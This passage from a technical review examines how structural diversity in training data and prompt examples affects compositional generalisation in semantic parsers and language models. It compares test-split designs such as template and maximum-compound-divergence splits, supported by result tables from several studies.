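If unfamiliar numbering and order were the main problem, participial phrases in subjects alone should have fixed it. The drop to 0.2% counts against that explanation. The 32.0% is an average over training runs that varied widely, with a standard deviation of 17.6 points.

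The last two rows favour coverage. When the logical form represents "painting" like another preposition, the training data in effect contains the tested structure with a different word, so the model only has to extend that structure to "in", "on" and "beside".

Neither training set contains a prepositional phrase in a subject, so coverage of the tested structure cannot explain the difference between 32.0% and 0.2%. A difference in the correlation between prepositional phrases and objects cannot explain it either, because every prepositional phrase in both sets occurs in an object.

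The broader correlation between the kind of modifier and its position does change. When participial phrases occur only in subjects and prepositional phrases only in objects, the kind of modifier predicts the position perfectly. When participial phrases occur in both positions, they no longer predict the position, and the model has evidence that a modified noun phrase can go in either place. Moisio and colleagues similarly argue that the model learns to treat noun phrases as one interchangeable type when it sees different kinds of noun phrase in the same positions.

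### Adding variety step by step

Moisio and colleagues then rewrote COGS with a slightly different logical form and added one kind of variety at a time. Each row of the table includes the additions in the rows above it.

| Added to the training data | Accuracy on the test with modified subjects |
|---|---|
| Nothing, apart from extra sentences of the original kinds | 1.7% |
| Participial phrases in subjects | 6.2% |
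| Participial phrases in objects | 16.8% |
| Adjectives | 26.0% |
| Relative clauses, such as "that walked" | 55.4% |
| Plural nouns | 69.3% |
| New verb tenses | 73.3% |
| Two artificial kinds of noun phrase | 92.4% |

These additions made the dataset about 60% larger. To check whether size was responsible, the researchers enlarged the original dataset by the same amount, replacing words in existing sentences with others of the same class. Accuracy fell from 2.1% to 1.7%, so more of the same kind of data did not help.

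The new verb tenses are another check because they add variety without adding a new kind of noun phrase. Moisio and colleagues expected them to have little effect, and the rise of four points was less than half the standard deviation between runs. This makes it less likely that just any kind of variety would have worked as well.

Throughout the table, prepositional phrases never occur in subjects during training, so one spurious correlation, between prepositional phrases and objects, remained perfect even as accuracy rose above 90%. A parser can therefore learn to overcome a correlation without seeing a direct counterexample, if similar phrases show that the correlation is not a general rule.

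### Words and structures in SCAN

The researchers compared words with structures more directly using SCAN, a dataset that pairs commands such as "look left twice" with sequences of actions. They made 120 versions of the training set, varying the number of verbs, verb phrases and whole-command structures. They kept the versions close in size, except for the one with no additions, which was smaller. For each type, they included one item, such as the verb "jump", in only one simple training example and then tested it in longer commands.

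Accuracy rose from about 0–3% with little diversity of the relevant type to about 60–90% with much more. The pattern was similar for words and for structures, which supports the claim that structures looked harder in earlier tests because those tests included fewer kinds of them. In COGS, each word class tested has between 20 and about 400 words, but there are only three kinds of noun phrase.

As in COGS, the extra verbs only provided more examples of how verbs can be used, without weakening the link between "jump" and its one simple command. AMI would probably fall anyway, because the larger vocabulary adds many rare parts, as in sample C. A researcher who looked only at AMI and accuracy could wrongly conclude that accuracy improved because the correlation involving "jump" had weakened.

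More diversity in other types sometimes helped and sometimes hurt. Adding 90 kinds of verb phrase raised accuracy on "jump" from 3% to 14% with 10 extra verbs, but lowered it from 93% to 76% with 90 extra verbs. Moisio and colleagues attribute the drop to the dataset's fixed size, which leaves fewer examples of each structure as more structures are added. A sampler with a limited training budget faces the same trade-off.

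### Results on a wider set of structures

Type diversity helped less consistently on SLOG, an extension of COGS that tests more kinds of new structure. Changes to the training data and the logical form together raised average accuracy from 27.7% to 47.7%, and Moisio and colleagues attribute most of the gain to more varied noun phrases. Accuracy on prepositional phrases in subjects rose from near zero to about 35%, but on relative clauses in subjects it rose only from 0.0% to 1.8%.

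One result from SLOG fits the correlation explanation well. In "What did Liam notice that Benjamin ate?", the logical form has to state the tense of both "notice" and "ate". The original data uses only one tense, so a model rarely has to track which verb a tense belongs to. When the training data also included other tenses, errors that consisted only of attaching something to the wrong variable fell from 22.9% of all errors on these questions to 2.6%. SLOG suggests that the variety encouraged the models to track the variables more carefully.

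Superficial details of the logical form also affected errors. In one common error, the model wrote the question mark for the unknown person or thing more than once. Changing only the order of terms reduced the share of outputs with this error from 63.2% to 18.1% on one kind of question.

All these experiments used small Transformers that had not been pretrained on ordinary text. Moisio and colleagues report that, in work by Jabbar and colleagues, pretrained language models, whose training text already contains such structures, had no trouble with the COGS test. The results are therefore better evidence about how training data affects learning than about what current language models can do.

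### The conflict with compound divergence

Keysers and colleagues found that accuracy on CFQ fell as compound divergence rose, and suggested that this measure captures the core difficulty of compositional generalisation. Moisio and colleagues found the opposite in their SCAN datasets. The correlation between compound divergence and accuracy was 0.94 for new verbs, 0.96 for new verb phrases and 0.89 for new whole-command structures.

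Divergence rose for different reasons in the two studies. In CFQ, a higher divergence mostly means that the test contains more combinations that are missing from training. In the SCAN experiment, the researchers kept the test set fixed and added structures to the training set that do not occur in the test. This made the two sets less alike but gave the model more evidence about how each type behaves.

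The new results show that compound divergence is not a general measure of difficulty, because it can't distinguish a harder test from a more varied training set. They do not overturn the finding on CFQ, where the researchers kept the atoms similar between training and test. In SCAN, the difference in atoms grew too.

### Which explanation each result favours

| Result | Explanation it favours |
|---|---|
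| Diverse samples contain more rare subtrees (Gupta and colleagues) | Coverage, though the analysis does not link it to accuracy |
| Lower AMI goes with higher accuracy (Gupta and colleagues) | Either |
| Skewed pairs of letter substitutions do little harm unless some are missing (Pruthi and colleagues) | Coverage |
| Skewed positions lower accuracy steadily (Pruthi and colleagues) | Weaker correlations |
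| Accuracy falls as colour and shape become more correlated (del Río and colleagues) | Weaker correlations, though coverage changed too |
| Participial phrases that share a logical form with prepositional ones work even in subjects only (Moisio and colleagues) | Coverage |
| Participial phrases with their own logical form help much more in both positions than in subjects only (Moisio and colleagues) | Weaker correlation between the kind of modifier and its position, or learning a shared type |
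| Extra verbs help with "jump" (Moisio and colleagues) | Learning a shared type |

Weakening spurious correlations probably accounts for some of the benefit of diversity, but the evidence for this is stronger in the later experiments than in those that used a sampler for semantic parsing. For the parsers that Gupta and colleagues trained, the evidence is mainly a lower AMI, which can result simply from a sample containing more rare subtrees. Coverage is a better-supported explanation for those parsers because of Bogin and colleagues' finding about missing structures. Type diversity may also have contributed, since a sampler that looks for new subtrees will tend to find more ways of building each type of phrase, but nobody has measured it in those training sets.

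## How should a test set be built to cover unfamiliar structures?

Semantic parsing datasets often pair one program with many wordings of the same request. Keysers and colleagues report that Advising, a text-to-SQL dataset, has 4,570 questions but only 211 different database queries, or about 22 questions per query. If the examples are split at random, most queries in the test set will also be in the training set. A parser can then score well by recognising a reworded question and repeating the query it learned.

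Finegan-Dollak, Kummerfeld and colleagues (2018) showed in *Improving Text-to-SQL Evaluation Methodology* that this kind of split measures how well a system handles different wordings, but only partly measures how well it handles new queries. They therefore proposed a second split to use alongside it. *Battle of the Large Language Models* (2023) used the second split for the same reason when comparing six language models on text-to-SQL.

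### Holding out whole templates

In this second kind of division, now called a template split, researchers randomly assign whole templates to training or test. Gupta and colleagues also require every symbol in the test programs to occur in training, since no parser could infer the name of a function missing from its training data.

A score on a template split is the share of programs a parser gets right when their overall shape is new. But a held-out template may differ from a training template by only one operator, and the score doesn't show how often this happens. Bogin and colleagues fine-tuned two sizes each of BART and T5, a similar pre-trained model, and the four models averaged 94.6% on COVR's template splits and 54.2% on Overnight's. Many of COVR's templates are probably close variants of one another.

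If the grammar that generated the data is available, a researcher can hold out particular constructions instead of random templates. For example, half of the quantifiers (words such as "all" and "some") might occur only in the test set. Bogin and colleagues made 124 splits of this kind for COVR.

### Keeping the atoms alike and changing the compounds

Keysers and colleagues control directly how far the test set differs from the training set. They compare how often each atom and each compound occurs in the two sets, using a measure called the Chernoff coefficient:

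C_α(P‖Q) = Σ p_k^α × q_k^(1 − α)

Here p_k is the share of item k in the training set and q_k is its share in the test set. The coefficient is 1 if the two distributions are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common. The two divergences are

atom divergence = 1 − C_0.5(training atoms ‖ test atoms)

compound divergence = 1 − C_0.1(training compounds ‖ test compounds)

An α of 0.5 gives the training and test sets equal weight. With an α of 0.1, whether a compound occurs in training at all matters much more than how often it occurs. Suppose there are only two compounds, and one makes up 90% of the test set. The table shows how the divergence depends on that compound's share of the training set.

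| Share of the compound in training | Divergence with α = 0.1 | Divergence with α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| 1% | 0.30 | 0.59 |
| 0% | 0.87 | 0.68 |

With α = 0.1, cutting the share from 10% to 1% adds 0.15 to the divergence, while removing the last 1% adds 0.57.

To build a split, an algorithm starts with empty training and test sets and adds examples to each in turn. It picks the example that keeps atom divergence and compound divergence closest to their targets, and it sometimes removes an example to undo a poor choice. A maximum compound divergence (MCD) split has the highest compound divergence the algorithm can reach while keeping atom divergence at or below 0.02.

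The next table compares ways of splitting CFQ. The third row is a template split, with query patterns as the templates.

| Split of CFQ | Atom divergence | Compound divergence | Test query patterns also in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.000 | 0.000 | 73% |
| Longer queries in the test set | 0.033 | 0.176 | 0% |
| New query patterns in the test set | 0.000 | 0.008 | 0% |
| MCD (three splits) | 0.020 | 0.69–0.71 | 2–8% |

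The template split has almost no compound divergence. Every query pattern in its test set is new, but the smaller combinations inside those queries appear about as often as they do in training.

Keysers and colleagues trained three kinds of neural network on about 96,000 examples from CFQ and, separately, on about 8,000 from SCAN, the dataset of simple commands.

| Network | CFQ, random | CFQ, MCD | SCAN, random | SCAN, MCD |
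|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM with attention | 97.4% | 14.9% | 99.9% | 6.1% |
| Transformer | 98.5% | 17.9% | 100.0% | 1.1% |
| Universal Transformer | 98.0% | 18.9% | 99.9% | 1.2% |

They also made CFQ splits with compound divergences between zero and the maximum. Compound divergence accounted for 81–88% of the variation in accuracy between splits (R² of 0.81 to 0.88), while the difference in length between training and test examples accounted for only 11–22%. Length still matters a little when interpreting an MCD score, because the test queries in MCD splits are longer on average than the training queries.

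Compound divergence doesn't capture everything that makes a split hard. The three CFQ splits have nearly the same divergence, but the networks scored between 29% and 37% on the first and must have averaged below 14% on the other two. The most common error on the first split was leaving out part of the query. For example, the best network left out "female" when given a question about a "female Spanish film producer".

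Keysers and colleagues advise tuning a model's settings on a random split, because tuning on items that resemble the test set would leak information about which new combinations to expect.

### What makes one test item harder than another?

Compound divergence describes a whole split, but Bogin and colleagues wanted to predict whether a parser would get a particular item right. They first checked whether different models fail on the same items. Their four models were either all right or all wrong on 75–87% of the items, depending on the dataset. The figure would have been 16–57% if each model had made as many errors as it did, but on random items. Difficulty therefore depends largely on the item and the training data, at least for models as similar as these.

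They argue that an item is hard if its program contains an unobserved local structure, a small connected piece that never occurs in the training programs. They consider pieces of two to four nodes and count links between neighbouring siblings as well as between parent and child. An unobserved structure is less of a problem if the training set contains a similar one. Two structures count as similar only if they have the same shape and differ in one symbol.

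Bogin and colleagues compare two symbols by looking at which other symbols occur next to them in the training programs. In one example, `exists` and `most` both occur under `or` and under `and`, so their parents match by 100%. They have two different children between them and share one of them, `find`, so their children match by 50%. The similarity of the two symbols is the average, 75%. The full calculation also compares the symbols' left and right siblings.

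The easiness of a program p is

ê(p) = min over s in S(p) of [ max over t in S(train) of sim(s, t) ]

S(p) is the set of local structures in the program, and S(train) is the set in all the training programs. The inner part finds each structure's closest match in training, and the outer part keeps the worst match. Suppose a program contains `exists` under `or`, and the closest match in training is `most` under `or`. If training contains all the program's other structures, the program's easiness is 0.75. If one more structure had no similar counterpart in training, the easiness would drop to zero, however familiar the rest of the program was.

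To test this rule, Bogin and colleagues counted an item as easy if most of the four models got it right. They measured the rule by AUC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen easy item higher than a randomly chosen hard one. Guessing gives about 50%. For each dataset, the table shows the best of three versions of the rule, which use structures of up to two, three or four nodes.

| Dataset | Best local-structure rule | Pairs of neighbouring symbols in the program text | Program length |
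|---|---|---|---|
| COVR | 93.3% | 88.5% | 49.7% |
| Overnight, generated sentences | 91.0% | 58.2% | 45.9% |
| Overnight, human sentences | 78.4% | 52.4% | 55.3% |
| Schema2QA | 81.6% | 69.7% | 43.4% |
| ATIS | 81.4% | 69.9% | 47.4% |

Choosing the rule's best version after seeing the results favours it slightly, but even its worst version beat both alternatives on every dataset. The rule did less well on Overnight's human-written sentences than on the generated ones, probably because it ignores wording, which can also cause errors. Allowing for similar structures made a clear difference only on COVR, where ignoring them lowered the two-node rule's AUC from 93.3% to 85.1%.

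The models' errors also support the explanation. In one COVR item, `exists` had to follow `or`, a pair missing from training. All four models wrote the program correctly up to that point and then produced something else, such as `there` or `eq`. When a model failed on a COVR program with an unobserved pair, its first mistake was at the second symbol of such a pair 76.5% of the time. On the other datasets the figure was 28% to 45%, which is harder to interpret without knowing how often this would happen by chance.

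Easiness averaged over a whole split also predicted accuracy better than compound divergence did. Its correlation with mean accuracy was between 0.62 and 0.79 on COVR and between 0.83 and 0.91 on generated Overnight sentences. A version of compound divergence calculated from program trees had correlations of 0.36 and 0.60. Easiness may predict better because it considers similar structures, and because researchers designed compound divergence to build splits rather than predict scores.

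### Withholding a structure and everything like it

If this explanation is right, removing a structure and all similar ones from training should make a test very hard. Bogin and colleagues did this by choosing a pair of neighbouring nodes, finding every similar pair, and moving all programs that contain any of these pairs into the test set. The table gives exact match averaged over many such splits and the same four models.

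| Split | COVR | Overnight |
|---|---|---|
| Template split | 94.6% | 54.2% |
| Withhold similar pairs of either kind (parent–child or sibling) | 32.8% | 23.1% |
| Withhold similar parent–child pairs only | 19.7% | 8.4% |
| Withhold half of the similar parent–child pairs | 92.6% | 38.6% |

Comparing the last two rows gives the best evidence that similar structures matter. When half of the similar pairs stayed in the training set, accuracy on COVR was almost as high as on the template split.

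The scores behind these averages vary widely. When Bogin and colleagues withheld parent–child pairs, the standard deviation on COVR was 34.6 points, larger than the average. Many scores must therefore have been close to zero, while others were high. A single split of this kind could misrepresent how well a parser performs, so researchers need to average over many.

### A varied test set without a deliberate gap

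Gupta and colleagues build a test set by applying their subtree sampler to the whole dataset, and they use the remaining examples as the training pool. They compare this to testing a classifier on equal numbers of each class even when the training data is unbalanced. The test set covers many more structures than a random one, but the procedure is not designed to keep those structures out of training.

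In one experiment, BART-base was trained on either random or structurally diverse samples from the pool, then evaluated on a diverse test set and an IID one. The diverse test was harder, especially for parsers trained on random samples. As the training budget grew, parsers trained on diverse samples quickly did about as well on the diverse test as on the IID test, except on ATIS.

Gupta and colleagues conclude that the test is hard because it covers structures that a random training set may lack. The results fit this explanation, but similar samplers produced the diverse training sets and the test set, so the two probably have a similar mix of structures. Some of the diverse training sets' advantage may come from this match.

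They don't explain why the gap stayed open on ATIS. One possible reason is that ATIS is small for its variety, with 41,536 different subtrees in 5,037 examples. Choosing a varied test set may then remove the only examples of some structures from the pool, leaving a gap that no training sample can fill. SM-CalFlow also has many rare structures, but it has about 20 times as many examples.

| Design | What goes into the test set | What a low score may mean |
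|---|---|---|
| IID split | Random examples | The parser fails on programs of the kinds common in the dataset |
| Template split | All examples of randomly chosen templates | It fails on new overall shapes, or on new pieces inside them |
| MCD split | Examples with familiar atoms in unfamiliar compounds | It fails on new combinations, or on longer programs |
| Withheld local structures | Every example with a chosen structure or a similar one | It fails on something for which training offered little guidance |
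| Diverse test set | A wide range of structures from the whole dataset | It fails on uncommon structures, whether or not training included them |

A parser's rank can also depend on the test. Moisio and colleagues cite a 2023 comparison by Sun and colleagues, in which models ranked differently across benchmarks that were all meant to measure compositional generalisation. Anyone who claims that one parser generalises better than another should therefore say which kind of train-test split they used.

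### Accuracy in ordinary use

Accuracy on a diverse test set is not an estimate of how often a parser will be right in ordinary use. Suppose 90% of users' requests need template A, 9% need template B and 1% need template C, and that a parser gets 95%, 60% and 20% of them right, respectively. Its accuracy would be about 91% in ordinary use, but about 58% on a test with equal numbers of each template.

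One solution is to report a separate score for each kind of program. A researcher who knows how common each kind is can then calculate the overall accuracy as a weighted average, here 0.90 × 95 + 0.09 × 60 + 0.01 × 20 = 91.1%. This works if the test items are typical of their kind. A random test of 30 items would contain no example of template C about 74% of the time, so it would give no score for that template.

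*A Demonstration of SQLyzr* (2026) describes a text-to-SQL benchmark that takes this approach. The benchmark reports scores for each category and subcategory of query, and includes a subset in which the categories are as common as in SQLShare, a collection that reflects real use of SQL.

An IID test may not estimate accuracy in ordinary use either. The questions in COVR and in the Schema2QA data that Gupta and colleagues used come from a grammar, so how often a structure appears in a random sample depends on the choices of the grammar's author rather than on what users ask.

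### Is it fair to test what training never showed?

A parser may fail on a held-out structure because it generalises poorly or because the training data did not determine the right answer. *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference* (Geiger, Karttunen and colleagues, 2019) defines a fair training set as one that rules out the second cause. The definition uses a very simple learner that is given the tree structure of each input and, during training, the correct value at every node. For each function in the tree, the learner stores a table of the inputs and outputs from training. A training set is fair if this learner then performs the task perfectly.

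A small example uses the values true (T) and false (F). "Not" reverses a value and "same" leaves it unchanged. "If A then B" is false only when A is true and B is false.

| Training example | Value after "then" | Value of the whole |
|---|---|---|
| if T then same(F) | F | F |
| if T then not(F) | T | T |
| if F then not(T) | F | T |
| if F then same(T) | T | T |

These four examples cover both inputs of "not", both inputs of "same" and all four inputs of "if", so the learner can work out the four sentences it has not seen. For "if T then not(T)", it looks up not(T), which is F, and then "if T then F", which is also F. Without the third training example, it would have no entry for not(T), and the test would be unfair.

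A fair test can still be difficult. Geiger and colleagues built an artificial inference dataset of sentences such as "every tall kid happily kicks every rock". Its 500,000 training examples covered only the combinations that fairness requires. During training, all the models also received the correct relation for every pair of phrases, which fairness also requires. Four standard neural networks of the time got 47–54% of the test items right, while guessing would give 33%. Two networks that compared the premise and the hypothesis phrase by phrase got 80% and 90%. Without the phrase labels, every model failed.

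By this standard, many tests of compositional generalisation are unfair. One is the COGS test in which phrases such as "in the oven" modify a subject for the first time. The simple learner has no entry for a sentence with such a subject. Moisio and colleagues accept that all three COGS tests of new structures are unfair in this sense, but they consider the definition too strict. Geiger and colleagues state a condition that is sufficient for fairness but treat it as necessary. Training sets that don't meet the condition might also give a model enough information to generalise.

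Moisio and colleagues also argue that people understand sentence structures they have never encountered. Their example is a sentence whose subject is a long clause about a hedgehog that ate most of a cake and went to sleep in her burrow. The comparison between people and neural networks is not very strong, because people have years of experience with language and the networks tested on COGS start with none.

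A better reply comes from their own COGS experiments, where more varied noun phrases in training let the model handle most modified subjects, even though the simple learner would still have had no entry for those subjects. Training data can therefore support a generalisation without containing direct examples of it.

Fairness is therefore a matter of degree, and the easiness score of Bogin and colleagues is one way to estimate it. Failing on a program with an easiness of 0.75 is better evidence of a weak parser than failing on one with an easiness of zero. The low scores on the splits that withhold every similar structure mainly show what these parsers cannot infer without guidance, and are weaker evidence of a fault that a better parser could have avoided.

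### How easy wrong answers bring shortcuts back

When a model judges answers rather than writing them, the choice of wrong answers can undo a careful split. *Improving Compositional Generalization in Classification Tasks via Structure Annotations* (Kim, Ravikumar and colleagues, 2021) turned CFQ into a yes/no task in which the model decides whether a question and a query mean the same thing. The matching pairs come from CFQ. The other pairs combine a question with either a random query or a wrong query that a trained parser had written for it.

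For the question "Did M0's founder produce M1?", where M0 and M1 stand for names, a parser's wrong query swaps the names and checks whether M1's founder produced M0. One random query is about a film that M3 and M4 edited. A model could reject the random query just because M3 and M4 don't appear in the question, without understanding either text.

The table shows results on new items from an MCD split. There were three wrong queries for each right one, so a model that always answered "different" would score 75%.

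| Model | Accuracy, random wrong queries | Accuracy, parsers' wrong queries | AUC, random | AUC, parsers' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 95.5% | 82.3% | 99.2% | 83.1% |
| Transformer, 2 layers | 99.4% | 83.6% | 100.0% | 87.9% |
| Transformer, 6 layers | 98.9% | 84.1% | 99.9% | 87.4% |

Using random wrong queries removed nearly all the difficulty, even though the training and test compounds differed greatly. When the wrong queries came from the parsers instead, the models scored only 7 to 9 points above the 75% they would get by always giving the same answer.

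The harder version may have its own spurious cues. Parsers trained on CFQ often leave out part of a query, so a model might learn to treat short queries as incorrect. A partial-input baseline that hides the question would detect such a cue, but Kim and colleagues do not report one.

They also gave a Transformer the grammatical structure of each question and query, together with links between matching names, and limited its attention mostly to connected words. Its AUC rose to 97.2% with the same training pairs. The pairs evidently contained enough information for a much better result, so unfair data does not fully explain the earlier failures. However, the model also received the structure and links for the test items, which made the task easier.

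### Testing large language models

Holding out a structure is harder when the parser is a large language model. A researcher can control the fine-tuning and prompt examples, but usually not the pretraining data. A template missing from the prompt may be common on the web, and SCAN, COGS and CFQ have been public for years. A high score on one of their splits may therefore reflect familiarity with the structure.

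Researchers still use these splits. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) compares ordinary fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on SCAN, COGS, the CFQ MCD splits and GeoQuery, a small set of database questions. *The Curse of CoT* (2025) tested language models on tasks including SCAN by giving them examples in the prompt. Asking GPT-4o to write out its reasoning did not raise its SCAN score, but this result may not apply to newer models because GPT-4o is older and has no special training in reasoning.

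The clearest results for stronger models come from visual puzzles rather than semantic parsing. *COGITAO* (2025) uses a program to generate grids of coloured objects and sequences of transformations to apply to them, such as moving an object up or rotating it. Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's o3, which are trained in reasoning, performed reasonably well on familiar kinds of puzzle and coped with changes in grid size and objects. Their scores fell sharply when the test combined transformations in new ways. *COGITAO* concludes that scale alone does not solve the problem, but results from one generation of models cannot establish that, and newer models have since appeared.

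The same experiment offers a partial solution to the problem of earlier training. Some prompts gave the transformations descriptive names such as "rotate90", and others used arbitrary codes such as "t1", whose meaning the model had to work out from examples. The models did significantly better with the descriptive names, which let them use what they already knew about rotation. Arbitrary codes in newly generated puzzles make prior knowledge less useful, so they better test whether a model can combine rules it has just learned.

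## Does structural diversity help beyond semantic parsing?

Varied examples also help in language-model prompts and in image recognition, mainly when a test requires new combinations of familiar parts. On other tasks, such as math word problems, the gains are small or absent. These results are hard to compare because each group of researchers had to choose its own definition of structure.

### Choosing examples for a prompt

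A large language model can often do a new task when its prompt includes a few worked examples, with no change to the model itself. This is called in-context learning. A prompt has room for only a few examples, so a selection method chooses them from a larger pool. The usual method picks the examples whose inputs most resemble the user's request.

Choosing the examples most similar to a request can fill the prompt with near-copies. *Coverage-based Example Selection for In-Context Learning* (2023), by Gupta, Gardner and Singh, who also developed subtree sampling, illustrates this with the request "Add a meeting with Jim and his manager for tomorrow". The most similar examples all ask for a meeting with Jim tomorrow. None of them shows how to look up a manager, but a less similar example about meeting Doug and his boss does.

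Subtree sampling builds one training set for all future requests, so it tries to cover the whole pool. A prompt serves a single request and only needs to cover the structures in that request's program. But that program is what the language model is supposed to produce. Levy, Bogin and Berant (2022), in *Diverse Demonstrations Improve In-context Compositional Generalization*, get around this by guessing the structures first:

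1. Fine-tune a smaller model, T5, to translate requests into programs with names and numbers blanked out, and use it to predict one or more programs for the new request.
2. List the subtrees of the predicted programs, from largest to smallest.
3. Take the first subtree that the prompt does not yet contain. Among the examples that contain it, add the one most similar to the request.
4. Cross off every subtree in that example, and remove all examples with the same template from the pool.
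5. Return to step 3 until the prompt is full. If the list runs out, start it again.

They compared this method with two simpler ones. One selects examples that cover the words of the request instead of predicted subtrees. The other selects examples that are relevant to the request but share few subtrees with each other. They used Codex, an early OpenAI language model trained on code. All the methods were limited to 24 examples per prompt, so the amount of data was nearly constant.

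The table shows exact-match accuracy on GeoQuery (questions about US geography), SMCalFlow-CS (requests about calendars and staff charts) and COVR. Each SMCalFlow-CS test request combines both subjects, and the pool contains either 32 such requests or none.

| Test | Random | Most similar | Dissimilar to each other | Covering words | Covering predicted subtrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeoQuery, IID | 53.7% | 86.3% | 87.0% | 89.0% | 88.7% |
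| GeoQuery, new templates | 49.7% | 78.0% | 81.2% | 82.1% | 85.3% |
| SMCalFlow-CS, 32 combined requests in pool | 2.0% | 50.3% | 59.7% | 69.7% | 73.5% |
| SMCalFlow-CS, none in pool | 1.3% | 17.0% | 34.7% | 35.3% | 0.3% |
| COVR, new structures | 69.4% | 61.8% | 62.7% | 78.1% | 64.4% |

Each score comes from only 100 test items and three random seeds, so differences of a few points mean little. The largest gain remained on the full SMCalFlow-CS test set, where choosing examples to cover predicted subtrees scored 75.1% and choosing them by similarity scored 49.6%. Four examples chosen for coverage did about as well as 24 chosen for similarity.

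The method scored 0.3% because it depends on T5's predictions. T5 had no combined requests to learn from and got every program wrong, so the prompts covered the wrong structures. When Levy and colleagues took the subtrees from the correct program instead, accuracy rose to 40.7%. Covering words rather than subtrees came close to that accuracy without any prediction.

Variety alone was less useful than covering the right structures. Levy and colleagues measured the contents of the prompts for a version of SMCalFlow-CS with eight combined requests in the pool.

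| How the method chose examples | Distinct subtrees in the prompt | Share of the needed subtrees | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most similar | 2,139 | 70.0% | 34.0% |
| Dissimilar to each other | 4,212 | 76.1% | 44.0% |
| Covering predicted subtrees | 3,647 | 86.8% | 53.3% |

The prompts with the most distinct subtrees did not give the best results. This is evidence that coverage explains the gains, at least in prompts.

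### Selecting examples as a set

Gupta and colleagues avoid predicting a program. Their 2023 method lists aspects of the request itself, such as its words, and measures how well a set of examples covers them:

setcov(x, Z) = Σ max c(s, z)

Here x is the request and Z is the set of examples. The sum runs over the aspects s of the request, c(s, z) is how well example z covers aspect s, and the maximum is over the examples in Z. Each aspect is therefore scored by the example that covers it best, and a second example that covers it equally well adds nothing to that aspect's score.

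The next table uses invented scores for the request about Jim's manager.

| Example | Meeting | Manager | Tomorrow | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: a meeting with Jim tomorrow | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| B: an appointment with Jim tomorrow | 0.9 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| C: a meeting with Doug and his boss next week | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.8 |

A method that scores each example separately will choose A and B, which together cover 1.0 + 0.0 + 1.0 = 2.0. Choosing A and C gives 1.0 + 0.8 + 1.0 = 2.8. The algorithm repeatedly adds the example that raises the total most. When no example would raise the total, it starts a new round of coverage.

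In the main version of Gupta and colleagues' method, the aspects are the words of the request. A neural network represents each word as a list of numbers that depends on the rest of the sentence, and the method looks for the closest word in each example. The researchers tested it with eight examples per prompt, or fewer if eight did not fit, and averaged the results over several semantic parsing datasets.

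| Language model | Standard similarity | Word-by-word score, examples chosen separately | Word-by-word score, chosen as a set |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo (2.7 billion parameters) | 28.8% | 34.1% | 35.8% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 44.9% | 52.7% | 60.1% |
| Codex | 53.4% | 61.2% | 70.3% |

For Codex, nearly half of the 16.9-point gain came from a better measure of relevance, and the rest came from choosing the examples as a set. Only the gain from choosing them as a set is a benefit of diversity. It was much larger for Codex (9.1 points) than for the small GPT-Neo (1.7 points), possibly because a stronger model is better at combining parts from different examples.

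On four of the five other tasks in the paper's main comparison, choosing examples as a set made little difference. Accuracy went from 68.1% to 67.4% on the GSM8K mathematics problems, from 68.1% to 66.4% on a reading test that requires arithmetic, from 75.0% to 74.9% on judging whether two sentences are paraphrases, and from 76.7% to 78.6% on MultiNLI. On SST-2, a test of classifying film reviews by sentiment, reported accuracy fell from 90.9% to 61.5%, a drop so far out of line with the other results that it may be a misprint. All five were IID tests, in which one similar example may already show everything needed.

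### Do newer models still benefit?

Xiao, Zhao and Huang (2025), in *The Role of Diversity in In-Context Learning for Large Language Models*, ran similar comparisons on Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Mistral 7B. These open models date from 2024, so the results are newer than those for Codex but do not cover current systems.

They define diversity by distance. A neural network turns each input into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and two inputs are similar if their embeddings point in nearly the same direction. To fill a prompt, one of their methods repeatedly picks the example with the highest value of

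α × similarity to the request + (1 − α) × diversity

where diversity is one minus the example's average similarity to those already in the prompt. They set α to 0.5. Another method first reduces the pool to 100 varied examples, the same ones for every request, and then picks the most similar of these.

The table shows accuracy for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 with four examples per prompt.

| Task | Random | Most similar | Most similar of 100 varied examples | Balance of similarity and diversity |
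|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeoQuery | 12.5% | 62.8% | 33.8% | 71.1% |
| Film-review sentiment (SST-2) | 91.3% | 94.1% | 91.5% | 92.8% |
| Mathematics problems (GSM8K) | 82.2% | 82.0% | 82.1% | 81.7% |
| Reading comprehension (SQuAD) | 76.0% | 73.5% | 75.7% | 73.3% |

The GeoQuery result agrees with the earlier work. Balancing similarity and diversity also beat similarity alone by 9 to 11 points for Gemma and Mistral with four examples. The gain was larger on questions that a fine-tuned version of the model had failed to answer. For Llama, accuracy rose from 51.5% to 62.1% on those questions and from 79.3% to 83.7% on the rest.

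Xiao and colleagues conclude more broadly that diversity helps on harder tasks, including mathematics and reading. Their results support this only weakly. On GSM8K, the methods scored within about 1.2 points of each other for each of the three models. On SQuAD, random examples beat similar ones by more than two points, but adding diversity to similarity did not help. The gap looks more like a drawback of very similar examples than a benefit of selecting for variety.

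The tasks differ in how much a model has to learn from the prompt. GeoQuery uses a formal language that the models do not know well. Going from one similar example to four raised Llama's accuracy from 37% to 63% on GeoQuery, but only from 67% to 74% on SQuAD. If a model can already do the task and mostly needs to learn the answer format, covering more structures is unlikely to help much.

### New combinations in images

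In vision experiments, combinations of attributes such as shape and colour take the place of subtrees. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* uses two attributes with n possible values each, which gives n² combinations. During training, each value appears with k values of the other attribute. At test time, the model has to predict both attributes for the remaining combinations.

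When each attribute had three values and each value was paired with two partners, ResNet-50, a standard image network, recognised familiar combinations almost perfectly. On new combinations, its accuracy at reading coloured digits fell by about 78%. Accuracy on other attributes fell much less, by only about 3% for the orientation of a shape.

The researchers then tested whether more images would help. They increased the training set from 7,500 to 30,000 images, and to 120,000 for two of the datasets. Accuracy still fell by 60–80% on new combinations.

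However, this experiment used an extreme case in which each value was paired with only one other value. If every 3 is red and every red digit is a 3, more images of the same combinations can't break the correlation. The result doesn't show that more data is useless when the combinations already vary.

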